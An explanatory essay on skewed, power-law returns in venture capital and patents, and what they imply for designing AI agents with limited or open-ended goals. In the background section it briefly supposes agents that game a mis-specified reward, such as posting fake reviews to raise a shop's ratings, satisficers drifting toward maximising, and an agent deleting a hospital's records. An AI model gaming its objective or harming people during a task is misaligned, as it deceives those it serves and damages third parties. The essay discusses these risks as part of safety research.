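# Power-law returns in venture capital, patents and innovation, and what they imply for AI agents

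## Background: skewed payoffs, venture funds and AI agents with limited goals

In venture capital, the business of buying shares in young private companies, a few investments usually earn most of the money. For example, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel paid $500,000 in 2004 for about a tenth of Facebook, which was then a few months old. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) puts his gain at around $1.1 billion, some 2,200 times what he invested. Patents and inventions also tend to pay off unevenly, though the evidence differs from field to field. This matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, because developers have to decide how ambitious to make them. Very uneven payoffs look at first like a reason to make them as ambitious as possible.

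The figure of 2,200 is only a rough benchmark. Thiel and his investment funds sold 16.8 million Facebook shares for $640 million when the company went public in May 2012 and another 20 million for $395.8 million that August, according to CNN Money (2012), and they still held shares worth $112 million. Part of the money belonged to the funds' investors, not to Thiel. He also invested more than the initial $500,000. Morris (2019), in *Peter Thiel Has Largely Sold All of His Facebook Stock*, reports that he joined Accel Partners in a $12.7 million investment in May 2005 and took part in a $27.5 million one in April 2006. If Thiel and his funds put in just $1 million in total on those two occasions, the multiple on everything they paid drops to about 730. That is still enormous, but the multiple depends on which investments are counted.

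### Typical and average outcomes

Investors measure results like this by the return multiple, which is the money returned divided by the money invested. A multiple of 1x means the investor got the money back without profit, and 10x means the investor got back ten times the investment. The measure ignores time, so 3x after two years looks the same as 3x after twelve.

Take a portfolio of ten investments of $1 million each, with made-up results:

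| Number of companies | Return multiple | Money returned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0x | $0 |
| 3 | 0.5x | $1.5 million |
| 1 | 1x | $1 million |
| 1 | 2.5x | $2.5 million |
| 1 | 25x | $25 million |
| All 10 | 3x on average | $30 million |

The average multiple is 3x, because $10 million became $30 million. The median, the middle of the ten results, is only 0.5x, a loss of half the money. Without the best company, the other nine returned $5 million on $9 million. Both the average and the median are correct, but someone who judged the business by its typical investment would conclude that it loses money, even though it tripled its money overall.

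The same gap appears between whole portfolios. Othman repeatedly drew ten investments at random from 1,808 early ones made through AngelList, a platform for investing in startups. He compared each set of ten with a portfolio that put an equal sum into all 1,808. Before fees, the full portfolio beat about two-thirds of the small ones, because most sets of ten contained none of the biggest winners. Othman attributes this to a power law, a distribution in which extreme outcomes stay fairly likely.

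Uneven results can also come from convex payoffs, which rise faster than performance, so that exceptional performance earns disproportionately more than good performance. If nearly everyone uses the best search engine, for example, one that is slightly better than its rival may earn many times as much.

Convexity changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose one engineer's designs always score 5, while another's score either 0 or 10 with equal chance, so both average 5. If the payoff is the square of the score, the erratic engineer is the better hire, averaging 50 to the steady engineer's 25. If the payoff instead equals the score up to 5 and stays flat above that, the steady engineer is better, because the payoff is always 5 while the erratic engineer's averages 2.5.

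The payoff from startup shares is also convex at the bottom end. As Othman points out, a shareholder can lose no more than the stake, however badly the company does. The possible gain is a multiple of that stake.

### Venture funds and patents

Most venture money goes through funds. Outside investors such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families (the limited partners) promise money, and professional managers (the general partners) choose the companies. The managers collect the money in parts as they find investments. A fund's contract usually sets its life at about ten years, and by the end the managers should have sold the holdings and paid out the proceeds.

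A startup raises money in financing rounds, selling new shares each time at a newly negotiated price. Facebook held rounds in 2004, 2005 and 2006 and raised more each time, which is normal for a company that is doing well. Disappointed investors can decline to fund the next round. A fund makes a profit only when it sells its shares, usually when a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Until then, the fund's return multiples are partly estimates.

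Venture fund managers earn an annual fee and a share of the profits, known as carried interest. In *Fund Economics Report 2025*, Shad and Dowd (2025) analyzed about 2,000 private funds that use administration software from Carta, their employer. The median venture fund charged 2% a year while it was making investments and took 20% of the profits, and these rates had held steady across recent years. The median manager had contributed 1.7% of the fund from their own money.

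Leaving aside the annual fee, these terms give the managers of the made-up portfolio $4 million of its $20 million profit. If the portfolio had lost everything, they would have earned no profit share, but at the median they would have lost only $170,000 of their own money. So the managers' share adds a second convex payoff to the one from the startups, which gives them some reason to like long shots even more than their investors do.

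A patent is a different kind of asset with a partly similar pattern of payoffs. It gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, this right generally lasts 20 years from the filing date and applies only in the country or region that granted it, and in return the inventor must publish how the invention works. Owners usually pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, and a patent doesn't guarantee any income. WIPO notes that most patents cover improvements to existing inventions, not breakthroughs.

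### Agents with limited goals

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between steps. In the standard theory, its designers express the goal as a single number, the reward, and the agent, called a maximiser, looks for the course of action with the highest expected reward.

Some AI safety researchers want to avoid building maximisers. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) start from the difficulty of writing down what people want, since many tasks involve several considerations that do not reduce neatly to one number. If the number is slightly wrong, a maximiser may score well in a way nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. Researchers call this specification gaming. Goodhart's law is the related observation that a measure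 tends to become a poor guide once people turn it into a target. For example, an agent that maximises a shop's customer ratings may find that fake reviews cost less than better service. Researchers who worry about this expect it to become a major source of risk as agents grow more capable.

The alternative is a limited goal, an objective that is satisfied at some level, so that the agent gains nothing by exceeding it. Dima and colleagues specify a region of acceptable results instead of a quantity to maximize. In one of their examples, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. Buying an eleventh piece or bargaining the price down to ten cents does not help. Many different plans would meet the goal, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria, and its designers can set those criteria to favour cautious actions. Their algorithm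 guarantees that the results land in the acceptable region on average, though a single run can miss. It also assumes that the agent already has a full model of how its environment responds, which is available for few real tasks.

A satisficer is an agent that stops at the first result that meets its target. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted a theory of rational choice that fitted the information and computing power that people and animals have. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the usual rule, which is that the agent explores until it finds an action worth more than a set level, then stops searching and sticks with that action. Satisficing appeals to engineers partly because it is simpler than finding the best option and partly because, as *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) notes, it allows less risky decisions under uncertainty.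 Where payoffs are very skewed, avoiding risk may also mean missing the rare result that makes up for all the others.

An agent with a limited goal may keep working after it reaches the goal, because limiting what counts as success doesn't limit effort. Suppose that an agent has to make ten paperclips and gets no credit for more. If it maximises its chance of having succeeded, it can always count the paperclips again, since each count makes it a little surer. The essay *Satisficers want to become maximisers* contrasts this agent with a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips. The satisficer meets its target once it is 90% sure of having made ten, so it doesn't need to keep checking. As its title suggests, the essay argues that a satisficer would still have reason to become a maximiser.

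An open-ended agent, at the other end, keeps pursuing larger results and chooses its own subgoals, with no preset level or end date at which it is done. An example would be an agent told to build the most valuable company it can.

The objection to giving AI agents limited goals is that companies that do so will lose to competitors that don't. For example, two drug companies might use AI agents to search for a treatment. One company's agent stops at the first compound that meets the target, while the other's keeps searching and finds a compound that works slightly better. If doctors prescribe only the better drug, the second company gets the whole market, and the first must either remove its agent's limit or lose to firms that never set one. Companies face this pressure as long as extra performance keeps earning more money, even if none of them wants an unlimited agent for its own sake.

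That condition does not hold everywhere. A manufacturer that buys bolts to a fixed specification pays nothing extra for a bolt that exceeds it. Even where the condition holds, the value of an exceptional result does not by itself show that we need an agent that pursues such results without limit. The drug company could instead run a hundred agents, each tasked with proposing one adequate compound within a set budget, and keep the best, so no single agent would need to pursue an exceptional result. Dima and colleagues allow for roughly this arrangement, in which the overall aim is to maximise something but the subtasks have limited goals. It is uncertain whether this works as well, because some discoveries may require a long chain of steps that no limited attempt would complete.

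### Four kinds of limit

The question is whether very skewed payoffs favour open-ended AI agents, or whether many limited attempts, a few of which succeed greatly, can capture most of the same value. "Limited" can refer to the stake, the time, the goal or the harm to others, and limiting one of these does not necessarily limit the rest.

The stake is what the person paying for an attempt can lose. A bounded bet is an attempt with a fixed limit on the money, time or compute (computing power) it may use, but no limit on what it may gain. Thiel's first investment in Facebook was a bounded bet with a stake of $500,000. Giving an AI agent a budget of $100 to find the best design it can is also a bounded bet.

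Venture funds commonly have an end date set by contract, and such time limits can reduce gains as well as losses. CNN Money reported that on the day Facebook went public, Thiel committed to selling shares as soon as the rules allowed, whatever the price. He got about $20 a share. By July 2025 the stock was worth 37 times that, and Fortune (2025) estimated that he could have been $15 billion richer had he kept the shares. This comparison relies on hindsight, and the same rule would have saved him money on a company whose shares later collapsed.

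A limit on the goal has a different effect, because it can reduce gains without reducing the amount at risk. Suppose the investor in the made-up portfolio had decided to sell every company as soon as it reached 5x. The best company would return $5 million instead of $25 million, and the other nine results would stay the same. The portfolio would return $10 million in total, leaving no profit, even though each investment still risked $1 million. If the results had been less skewed, the same rule might have reduced the profit very little.

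Harm to others is the limit least likely to appear in an investor's own accounts. A shareholder can lose no more than the stake, but a company can injure customers or pollute a river, causing damage worth far more than its investors put in. Similarly, an AI agent with $100 to spend, an hour to run and a modest goal can still delete a hospital's records.

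## How a power law behaves

In the made-up portfolio of ten companies, a single 25x return turned a loss into a large profit. How often an investor can expect a return like that depends on how fast outcomes become rarer as they get larger. Human heights become rarer very quickly. The physicist Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest, while New York has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest American town. Heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, while city sizes roughly follow a power law.

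### The tail index

In a power law, the chance that an outcome X is larger than x is:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−k)

Here m is the smallest outcome the law covers, and k is the tail index. Suppose that successful investments follow this formula with m at 1x and k at 1.3. About 5% of them then return more than 10x, 0.25% return more than 100x, and one in 8,000 returns more than 1,000x. Raising the threshold tenfold always makes outcomes about 20 times rarer. Newman shows that only power laws look the same at every scale in this way. A lower k means a heavier tail. At k = 2, a tenfold increase makes outcomes 100 times rarer, compared with 10 times at k = 1.

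Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range. Othman, for example, fitted a power law only to the AngelList investments that had made money, because the others did not follow one. The calculations below cover only outcomes above m, so they overstate the average return of a real portfolio, which also contains failures.

Many sources instead report the density exponent, which they usually call alpha. It measures how fast the chance of landing in a narrow band around x falls as x rises, and it is always one higher than the tail index. Othman gives an alpha of about 2.3 for startup returns, which is a tail index of 1.3. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023) uses an alpha of 2.05, or a tail index of 1.05. Some authors use alpha for the tail index itself, so comparing figures requires checking the formula first. All values of k below are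 tail indices.

### How much the top holds

If k is above 1, the average outcome is k/(k − 1) times the minimum m. Because a power law has the same shape at every scale, outcomes above any higher threshold also average k/(k − 1) times that threshold. At k = 1.3 this factor is about 4.3, so investments that return more than 10x return about 43x on average.

The share of the total held by the top fraction p follows in two steps. First, the threshold x for belonging to that fraction satisfies (x/m)^(−k) = p, which gives x/m = p^(−1/k). Second, the share is p times the average outcome above x, divided by the average of all outcomes. The factor k/(k − 1) appears in both averages and cancels, leaving p times x/m:

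Share held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/k)

Small differences in k change the answer a lot:

| Tail index k | Share held by the top 1% | Share held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 80% | 90% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 59% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 5% | 22% |

Mistaking a density exponent of 2.3 for a tail index would put the top 1%'s share of the total at about 7% instead of 35%. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) calculates that the 80/20 rule, under which the top 20% hold 80% of the total, requires a k of about 1.16.

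The formula describes an unlimited supply of outcomes, and real samples usually look less concentrated than it predicts. In a sample of 100 investments, the top 1% is the single best one, and at k = 1.3 its median return is about 46x. When it returns 46x, the other 99 average about 3x, so it holds only about 13% of the total. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, analyse this bias and warn that it can make concentration appear to change when it hasn't. Measured concentration tends to rise as a sample grows or when two sets of data are merged. Returns may therefore look more concentrated in a study of 20,000 investments than in a study of 200, even if both sampled the same market.

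### The largest of many attempts

The number of draws that we should expect above x is n, the number of draws, times the chance that any one of them exceeds x. The largest draw typically lies near the point where this expected number equals one. Setting n × (x/m)^(−k) = 1 and solving for x gives:

Typical largest of n draws = m × n^(1/k)

At k = 1.3, the largest of 100 draws is typically around 35x and the largest of 1,000 is around 200x. Ten times as many draws therefore raise the largest value about sixfold, compared with about threefold at k = 2. Newman shows that the average size of the largest draw grows at the same rate when k is above 1.

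In a normal distribution, by contrast, the largest of 100 draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2, so the extra 900 draws add only about 0.7 standard deviations. The venture investor Jerry Neumann illustrates the contrast with height in *Power Laws in Venture* (Reaction Wheel, 2015). American men average 5 feet 10 inches, with a standard deviation of 3 inches, so the tallest of 1,000 men would be only about two inches taller than the tallest of 100.

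This affects whether many limited attempts can replace one ambitious attempt. Suppose the drug company with a hundred AI agents, each proposing one compound, ran a thousand instead. If the value of a compound followed a power law with k = 1.3, the best of the thousand would typically be worth six times as much as the best of the hundred, for ten times the cost. If the values followed a normal distribution with a modest spread, most of the extra money would be wasted.

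The calculation assumes the draws are independent, though. A thousand agents built on the same AI model may keep proposing similar compounds, in which case they would amount to far fewer than a thousand independent draws.

As k approaches 1, the largest draw grows almost in proportion to the number of draws. At k = 1, the best of n successful investments typically returns n times the amount invested in it. Neumann notes that if the investments are equal in size, this return covers the money put into all the successful ones.

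### Infinite averages

Whether a power law's average is finite or infinite depends on how much each tenfold band of outcomes (1x to 10x, 10x to 100x, and so on) adds to the total. At k = 1.3, each band contains a twentieth as many outcomes as the band before it, but those outcomes are ten times larger, so the band adds half as much to the total. The first band holds about half the value, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, and the sum stays finite.

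The average is infinite whenever k is 1 or lower. At k = 1, each band contains a tenth as many outcomes as the one before, but they are ten times larger, so every band adds the same amount to the average. Because there is no last band, the sum has no limit. When k is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

The variance, which measures spread, depends on squared outcomes, and these grow a hundredfold from band to band. The variance is infinite when k is 2 or lower. Averages therefore settle slowly, because a single huge draw can still move them. With a normal distribution, four times as many draws halve the typical error in the average. With a power law at k = 1.3, halving the error takes about 20 times as many draws.

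Even when a distribution has an infinite mean, any real sample from it has a finite average, since it contains a finite number of finite outcomes. But Newman explains that this average is a poor guide to the next sample. Most samples contain none of the rare giant outcomes and a few include one, so their averages differ enormously. The average also tends to rise as the sample grows.

Othman observes that if the mean return were infinite, any early-stage investment would be worth making at any price. Actual returns are bounded, because no company can outgrow the economy. Even if a company never issues another share, an investor who buys in when it is worth $5 million can make 1,000,000x only if its value reaches $5 trillion. Farina and colleagues also call unbounded returns unrealistic, based on past returns. They report that the maximum returns in venture capital ranged from 50x to 1,000x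 over the previous two decades. Even the first angel investment in Google, which they count among the largest successes in recent history, returned an estimated 20,000x.

A ceiling on returns makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the ceiling. At k = 0.96, successful investments return an average of about 6x with a ceiling of 100x, 9x with a ceiling of 1,000x and 12x with a ceiling of 10,000x. At k = 1.3, the same ceilings give averages of 3.5x, 3.9x and 4.1x, compared with 4.3x with no ceiling. So when k is close to or below 1, an estimate of the average return depends largely on a guess about the largest possible return, and past returns contain little information about that.

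Power laws with a ceiling on outcomes still tend to be more unequal than many distributions with exponentially falling tails, according to *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026).

### Growth that stops at a random time

Neumann also proposed a simple reason why venture returns might follow a power law. His model has only two ingredients, steady growth and a random exit, meaning the moment when the investor can sell. It works as follows:

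1. A company starts at a value of 1 and grows at a continuous rate g. After T years the investor's return multiple is e^(gT).
2. The company has the same small chance of an exit at every moment, however long the investor has already waited. If the average wait is i years, the chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−t/i).
3. The return exceeds x only if the company grows for longer than ln(x)/g years.
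4. Putting that time into the formula for the wait gives P(X > x) = e^(−ln(x)/(g × i)), which is the same as x^(−1/(g × i)).

The last expression is a power law with k = 1/(g × i). Faster growth or longer waits make the tail heavier.

Neumann estimated k from rules of thumb. He wrote that venture investors hold a company for four years on average and expect it to grow by about 30% a year, which is a continuous rate of 0.26. That makes k equal to 1/(0.26 × 4), or about 0.96, just inside the range where the mean is infinite. At this rate a company doubles in value every 2.7 years, and about half of the remaining companies exit in that time. Each doubling in value therefore leaves about half as many companies, almost exactly as in a power law with k = 1.

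Each extra year adds more to the payoff than the year before, so the average return exceeds the return after an average wait. With g at 0.20 and i at 4, a company that exits after exactly four years returns 2.2x, but the average over all exit times is 5x.

Neumann found his result close to estimates from venture data. This is limited support for the model, because the inputs are rough and k is sensitive to them. At the same growth rate, k is 1.28 if the average wait is three years and 0.77 if it is five. Neumann acknowledges that real companies grow more slowly as they get larger and that exits cluster around financing rounds. The model covers only returns above 1x, so it leaves out how many companies fail.

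A bigger problem is that the largest winners in the model are the companies that had the longest to grow. At 30% a year, a 2,200x return takes almost 30 years. Thiel's first Facebook investment returned roughly that in eight years, which requires growth of about 160% a year. The model can produce a distribution with the right shape, but real outliers seem to depend more on how fast a company grows than on how long it grows.

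Still, the model shows how a time limit affects returns. If the investor has to sell everything after ten years, the limit affects only the 8% or so of companies still in the portfolio, but it caps returns at 13.5x and lowers the average from infinity to 3.7x.

*Modulated Branching Processes, Origins of Power Laws and Queueing Duality* (2007) proves that randomly varying growth, like steady growth, leads to a power-law tail under quite general conditions, provided that it stops at a random time whose distribution has an exponential tail. *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) studies the same kind of process and argues that it has wide uses in economics because many economic models include growth in proportion to size.

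### The lognormal alternative

If the growth stops at a fixed time instead, the final values are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms roughly follow a normal distribution. For example, if every company's value changes by a random percentage each month and every investor sells after exactly five years, each final value is the starting value multiplied by 60 random factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of many independent random numbers tend towards a normal distribution.

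On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the chance of exceeding x is a straight line for a power law and a downward curve for a lognormal. The curve can be very slight. In Newman's example, the product of 100 random numbers that each typically vary by a factor of about 2.7 has to range over more than four powers of ten before the curve is visible. *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* explains that over a shorter range, the lognormal looks like a power law whose exponent changes slowly with the part of the range measured.

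Here is a power law with k = 1.3 next to a lognormal chosen to match it at 10x and 100x:

| Return above | Chance under the power law | Chance under the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 30x | 1 in 83 | 1 in 72 |
| 100x | 1 in 400 | 1 in 400 |
| 1,000x | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 10,000x | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 6.9 million |

Among 1,000 investments, the power law predicts 12 returns above 30x and the lognormal predicts 14, a difference too small to tell them apart. But their probabilities of a return above 10,000x differ by a factor of more than 40. The lognormal always has a finite mean and variance, so the puzzles about infinite averages arise only if the power law is right.

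### Testing one against the other

Researchers long identified power laws by plotting data on logarithmic scales and fitting a straight line. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, argue against trusting this method. In their tests on artificial data, several versions of it gave badly wrong exponents, and the calculated margins of error did not reveal the problem. They propose three steps instead.

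The first step is to estimate where the power law begins and how steep it is. For each possible minimum m, the estimate of the steepness k is the value that makes the data above m most probable, which equals one divided by the average of ln(x/m) over those data. The chosen m is the one for which the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data is smallest.

The second step checks whether the fit is plausible. A computer generates thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted power law, then fits a power law to each in the same way. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer of the artificial data sets lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data do from theirs. Passing this test means only that a power law could have produced the data.

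The third step is to compare the power law with a rival, such as the lognormal, by taking the ratio of the data's probability under each. A ratio close to one could easily arise by chance, so a further test checks whether it is far enough from one to favor either distribution. If it isn't, the data are not enough to choose between them.

The lognormal is usually hard to rule out. Clauset and colleagues applied the method to 24 data sets suspected of following power laws, including city populations, book sales and deaths in wars. They rejected the power law in seven, among them the fortunes of the richest Americans, for which Newman's review had estimated a k of about 1.09. But they could rule out the lognormal in only one of the 24, the sizes of files requested over the web, and the power law fit that one poorly too. The power law had its strongest support in the word frequencies of *Moby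 Dick*, but even there the direct comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive.

Power laws are hard to identify mainly because only the observations in the tail count as evidence. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 observations from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three typically passed as power laws. Even a large data set can have few observations in its tail. In their data on citations to 415,229 scientific papers, the power law covered only 3,455 papers, less than 1%, which were too few to distinguish it from a lognormal.

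The estimate of k is also uncertain when the tail has few observations. Its standard error is roughly k divided by the square root of the number of observations in the tail. With 50 observations and an estimate of 1.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.66. An investor with those data could not tell whether the mean is finite, even if the returns were known to follow a power law. This is a serious limitation for startup returns, where the largest successes are few and matter most.

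When statistical tests can't distinguish between distributions, Clauset and colleagues recommend asking which one a plausible mechanism would produce. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) also says there is "no silver bullet" for confirming a power law. For startups, considering the mechanism doesn't settle the question. Companies exit at unpredictable times, as in Neumann's model, but funds have end dates, which bring the process closer to growth over a fixed period.

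Whether returns follow a lognormal or a power law matters more as the number of attempts grows. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the typical largest return from about 39x to 176x under the lognormal in the table. That is a 4.5-fold increase, compared with sixfold under the power law, and either would give an investor a strong reason to make more bets. With a million draws, which cheap automated attempts might one day allow, the typical largest return is about 4,700x under the lognormal and 41,000x under the power law.

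## What the data show about returns on startup investments

Venture funds rarely publish what each of their investments returned, so the evidence comes from summaries that a few investors have released and from commercial databases that lack many sale prices. These sources count different things over different years, and each leaves out some companies.

### How often investments lose money

The venture firm Correlation Ventures compiled data on more than 21,000 financings of US companies between 2004 and 2013. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, reports that 65% of them returned less than the investors had put in, 10% returned at least 5x and 4% returned at least 10x. Levine, a venture investor, had relied on a more optimistic rule of thumb, that a third of companies fail, a third return the money and a third do well. Correlation later repeated the analysis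 with newer data and found that almost two-thirds of financings in the previous decade had lost money and fewer than 4% had returned at least 10x, according to Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much*.

These figures count each financing separately, so a company that raised four rounds appears four times. Returns can differ greatly between rounds in the same company because early investors usually pay much less per share, and they can profit even when later investors lose money.

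Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, grouped their data by company instead. For each US startup that received its first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009, they divided the total its venture investors got back by the total they had put in. About 55% of the startups lost money for their venture investors. The 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all the money returned. The paper cites similar figures from Sahlman's (2010) study of 11 early-stage venture firms. Pooling all of a company's rounds hides the very high multiples of its first investors, so company-level figures probably understate the skew in individual investments.

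*Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015) summarises investment records since 1985 that Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, gave to the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Across hundreds of funds, about 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns. Those investments had received only 4.5% of the money, so on average a dollar in them returned about 32 times as much as a dollar in the other investments. The other 95.5% of the money made a loss overall unless the whole portfolio returned more than about 2.4 times the money invested.

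| Source | What it counts | Share that lost money | Most successful group | Group's share of money returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation Ventures | Financings, 2004–2013 | 65% | 4% at 10x or more | Not given |
| Kerr and colleagues | Startups first funded 1985–2009 | 55% | 6% above 5x | About 50% |
| Sahlman | Investments by 11 firms | 64% | 8% above 5x | About 60% |
| Horsley Bridge | Investments by hundreds of funds since 1985 | Not given | Top 6% or so | About 60% |

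Each source has a different bias. Horsley Bridge tried to choose good funds, so its share of winners is probably above average. Correlation's data cover only companies that had gone public, found a buyer or closed, as the biotech investing blog LifeSciVC explains. That leaves out struggling companies that had not yet closed, but also successful ones that were still private. Because the samples were selected so differently, their roughly similar skew is probably not a coincidence.

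The skew extends beyond software. Biotech and drug companies received about a tenth of the financings in Correlation's data. LifeSciVC reports that 57% of those financings lost money, compared with 66% in other industries, and that 1.6% returned more than 20x, compared with 1.5% in other industries.

Dixon also found that the best funds lost money on individual investments more often than merely good funds did. Investments that returned more than 10x averaged almost 70x in the best funds, against about 20x in good funds. But Dixon ranked the funds by how well they had done, so a fund could enter the top group because it happened to own one enormous winner. The comparison therefore can't show whether the larger successes came from accepting more failures or from luck.

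### Companies whose value is unknown

Outsiders usually learn what a private company is worth when it raises money, finds a buyer or lists on a stock exchange. All of these are more likely when the company has done well, so selection bias makes the average of the known returns too high.

Where values were missing, Kerr and colleagues assumed that investors got back 1.5 times their money from acquisitions without a published price, and a quarter of their money from companies that were supposedly still in business but had raised nothing for three years. They report that a wide range of other assumptions gave similar results.

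Cochrane (2005) estimated the bias statistically in *The risk and return of venture capital*, using data on 16,613 financing rounds in 7,765 companies from 1987 to June 2000. About 21% of the rounds ended in a stock market listing, 20% in an acquisition and 9% in failure, and the rest were in companies still private. He could calculate a return for about three-quarters of the listings but only about a quarter of the acquisitions. The known returns from investment to exit averaged 698%, or about 8x the original investment, and the median was 184%, or about 2.8x.

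To see how bad the bias could be, suppose that every company goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every known return is then 10x, whatever happened to the other companies. However, the number of companies that reach 10x each year still contains information about all of them. Cochrane's correction uses that information:

1. Each investment starts with a value of $1. Every three months the value changes by a random percentage drawn from a lognormal distribution, partly in step with the stock market.
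2. The higher the value, the more likely the company is to go public or find a buyer in that quarter.
3. The lower the value, the more likely the company is to fail. If it neither exits nor fails, it continues to the next quarter.
4. A computer searches for the growth rate, spread and exit probabilities that make the actual record of exits, failures and surviving companies most probable.

The timing of exits is the most important evidence on how fast companies grew and how much their growth varied. About 10% of the investments exited in the first year, and the total then rose gradually. Cochrane gives a simplified example in which companies exit when they reach about 2.7 times their starting value. Ten percent would exit in the first year if the typical company did not grow at all but growth varied very widely, or if nearly every company grew to almost 2.7 times its starting value. By the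 end of the second year, only 18% would have exited in the first case, but practically all in the second. In fact more than 80% were still private after two years, so typical growth must have been slow and the variation wide.

After the correction, Cochrane's estimate of the average return was 59% a year. He contrasts this with the uncorrected 698%, but that figure covers the whole time from investment to exit, so the two are not directly comparable. His log returns, which are the natural logarithms of the multiples, allow a fairer comparison. The known log returns averaged 72% a year, which means roughly doubling every year, while the corrected average was 15%, or growth of about 16% a year.

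Even after the correction, the average return of 59% a year is far above the companies' modest typical growth, because returns vary so widely. If log returns average zero with a standard deviation of 100%, the median investment only returns the money put in, but the average multiple is e^(1/2), or about 1.65x. Large gains raise the average more than large losses lower it, because no investment can fall below zero.

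Cochrane's data end in June 2000, soon after the peak of the dot-com boom, which could have inflated the estimates. He got similar results when he ignored everything after 1997, and also when he treated every company still private in June 2000 as worthless.

### Lognormal or power law

Cochrane found that a lognormal distribution described the known returns well, including most of the largest ones. Its predicted average was 632%, close to the actual 698%.

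Othman came to the opposite conclusion from the 1,808 AngelList investments. He fitted a lognormal to the data and compared it with his power law, which has a tail index of about 1.3. The lognormal matched the small multiples but underestimated how often investments returned about 10x or more. Othman rejected the lognormal because AngelList's best investment had returned more than 100x, which he considered virtually impossible under that distribution.

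But a return of 100x is virtually impossible only under the particular lognormal that Othman fitted. A lognormal with the average and spread of Cochrane's known log returns puts about one exit in 220 above 100x. Othman's curve also had to match the whole range of AngelList returns, most of which were small, so its poor fit in the tail does not rule out a lognormal fitted to the tail alone. He used the software of Clauset and colleagues to estimate the tail index, but he rejected the lognormal based on the plot and reports no result from their direct test of the lognormal against the power law.

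AngelList's returns were also largely estimates. AngelList generally valued companies at the share price in their latest financing round, without an outside audit. That price can overstate what earlier investors' shares are worth, because new investors often negotiate the right to get their money back first. The data included only investments that were at least a year old and had exited or changed in value by June 2019. Leaving out companies whose value had not changed creates the same selection problem that Cochrane tried to correct, since a successful company is more likely to raise a new round. But some of the young winners may have kept growing, which would make the final tail heavier than the one in the data.

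Cochrane's study has the opposite weakness, because his method can treat extreme returns as errors and is therefore poorly suited to measuring how common they are. His correction assumes that returns follow a lognormal distribution and allows for errors in the recorded values, which he estimated affect about 10% of exits. He also removed four returns above 30,000%, or about 300x, after checking them by hand. He had good reason to doubt them, since missing rounds can make returns look far too large. For instance, his edition of the database contained only the first of Yahoo's rounds, so money that later investors had put in was counted as part of the early investors' return.

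The lognormal that fits Cochrane's known returns would produce a 2,200x return, like Thiel's on Facebook, about once in two million exits. There have been far fewer venture exits than that. The comparison is slightly unfair because Thiel invested when Facebook was only months old and its range of possible outcomes was unusually wide, and because it is a famous case picked after the fact. But it suggests that a lognormal can fit nearly all venture returns and still badly underestimate how often the very largest occur.

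### Whether only ten deals matter

Investors have sometimes drawn a much stronger conclusion from the skew. Cambridge Associates' *How Concentrated Is Value Creation in Venture Capital?* describes a common belief that only ten venture investments a year matter and that a similarly small group of firms makes them. If so, an investor without access to those firms should stay out of venture capital.

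Cambridge Associates, which advises large investors on choosing funds, tested this belief on investments first made between 1995 and 2012. Its paper *Venture Capital Disrupts Itself* ranks the investments from each year by total gain (value at the end of 2014 minus cost) and examines the top 100. In the late 1990s, the top ten made 57% of the top 100's gains. From 2000 onwards, they made 40% on average.

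The top investments were also spread across more firms and places than the belief implies. On average, 61 venture firms a year owned at least one of the top 100 investments. From 2000 to 2012, companies outside the United States produced an average of 20% of the top 100's gains, up from 5% in the late 1990s. Within the United States, at least 20% of the gains came from outside California, Massachusetts and New York.

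Returns were still skewed. The top 100 investments made at least 72% of all venture gains every year, and more than 100% in several years. A share can exceed 100% because losses elsewhere reduce the total. In the made-up portfolio of ten companies, the best one gained $24 million while the whole portfolio gained $20 million, so its share was 120%. In 2001 the top 100's share was 217%, so all the other investments together lost more than half of what the top 100 gained. For a sense of scale, Kerr and colleagues report that 1,001 US companies received venture money for the first time in 2010 alone.

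A power law also predicts roughly the split Cambridge Associates found. A power law has the same shape above any threshold, so the top ten of the top 100 should hold the same share of gains as the top 10% of any larger group. The 57% from the late 1990s corresponds to a k of about 1.3, and the later 40% to about 1.7. These percentages are shares of dollar gains, which depend on the size of each investment as well as its multiple, so they don't give the tail index of returns. But they show that the top ten can make less than half of the gains even when returns are very skewed.

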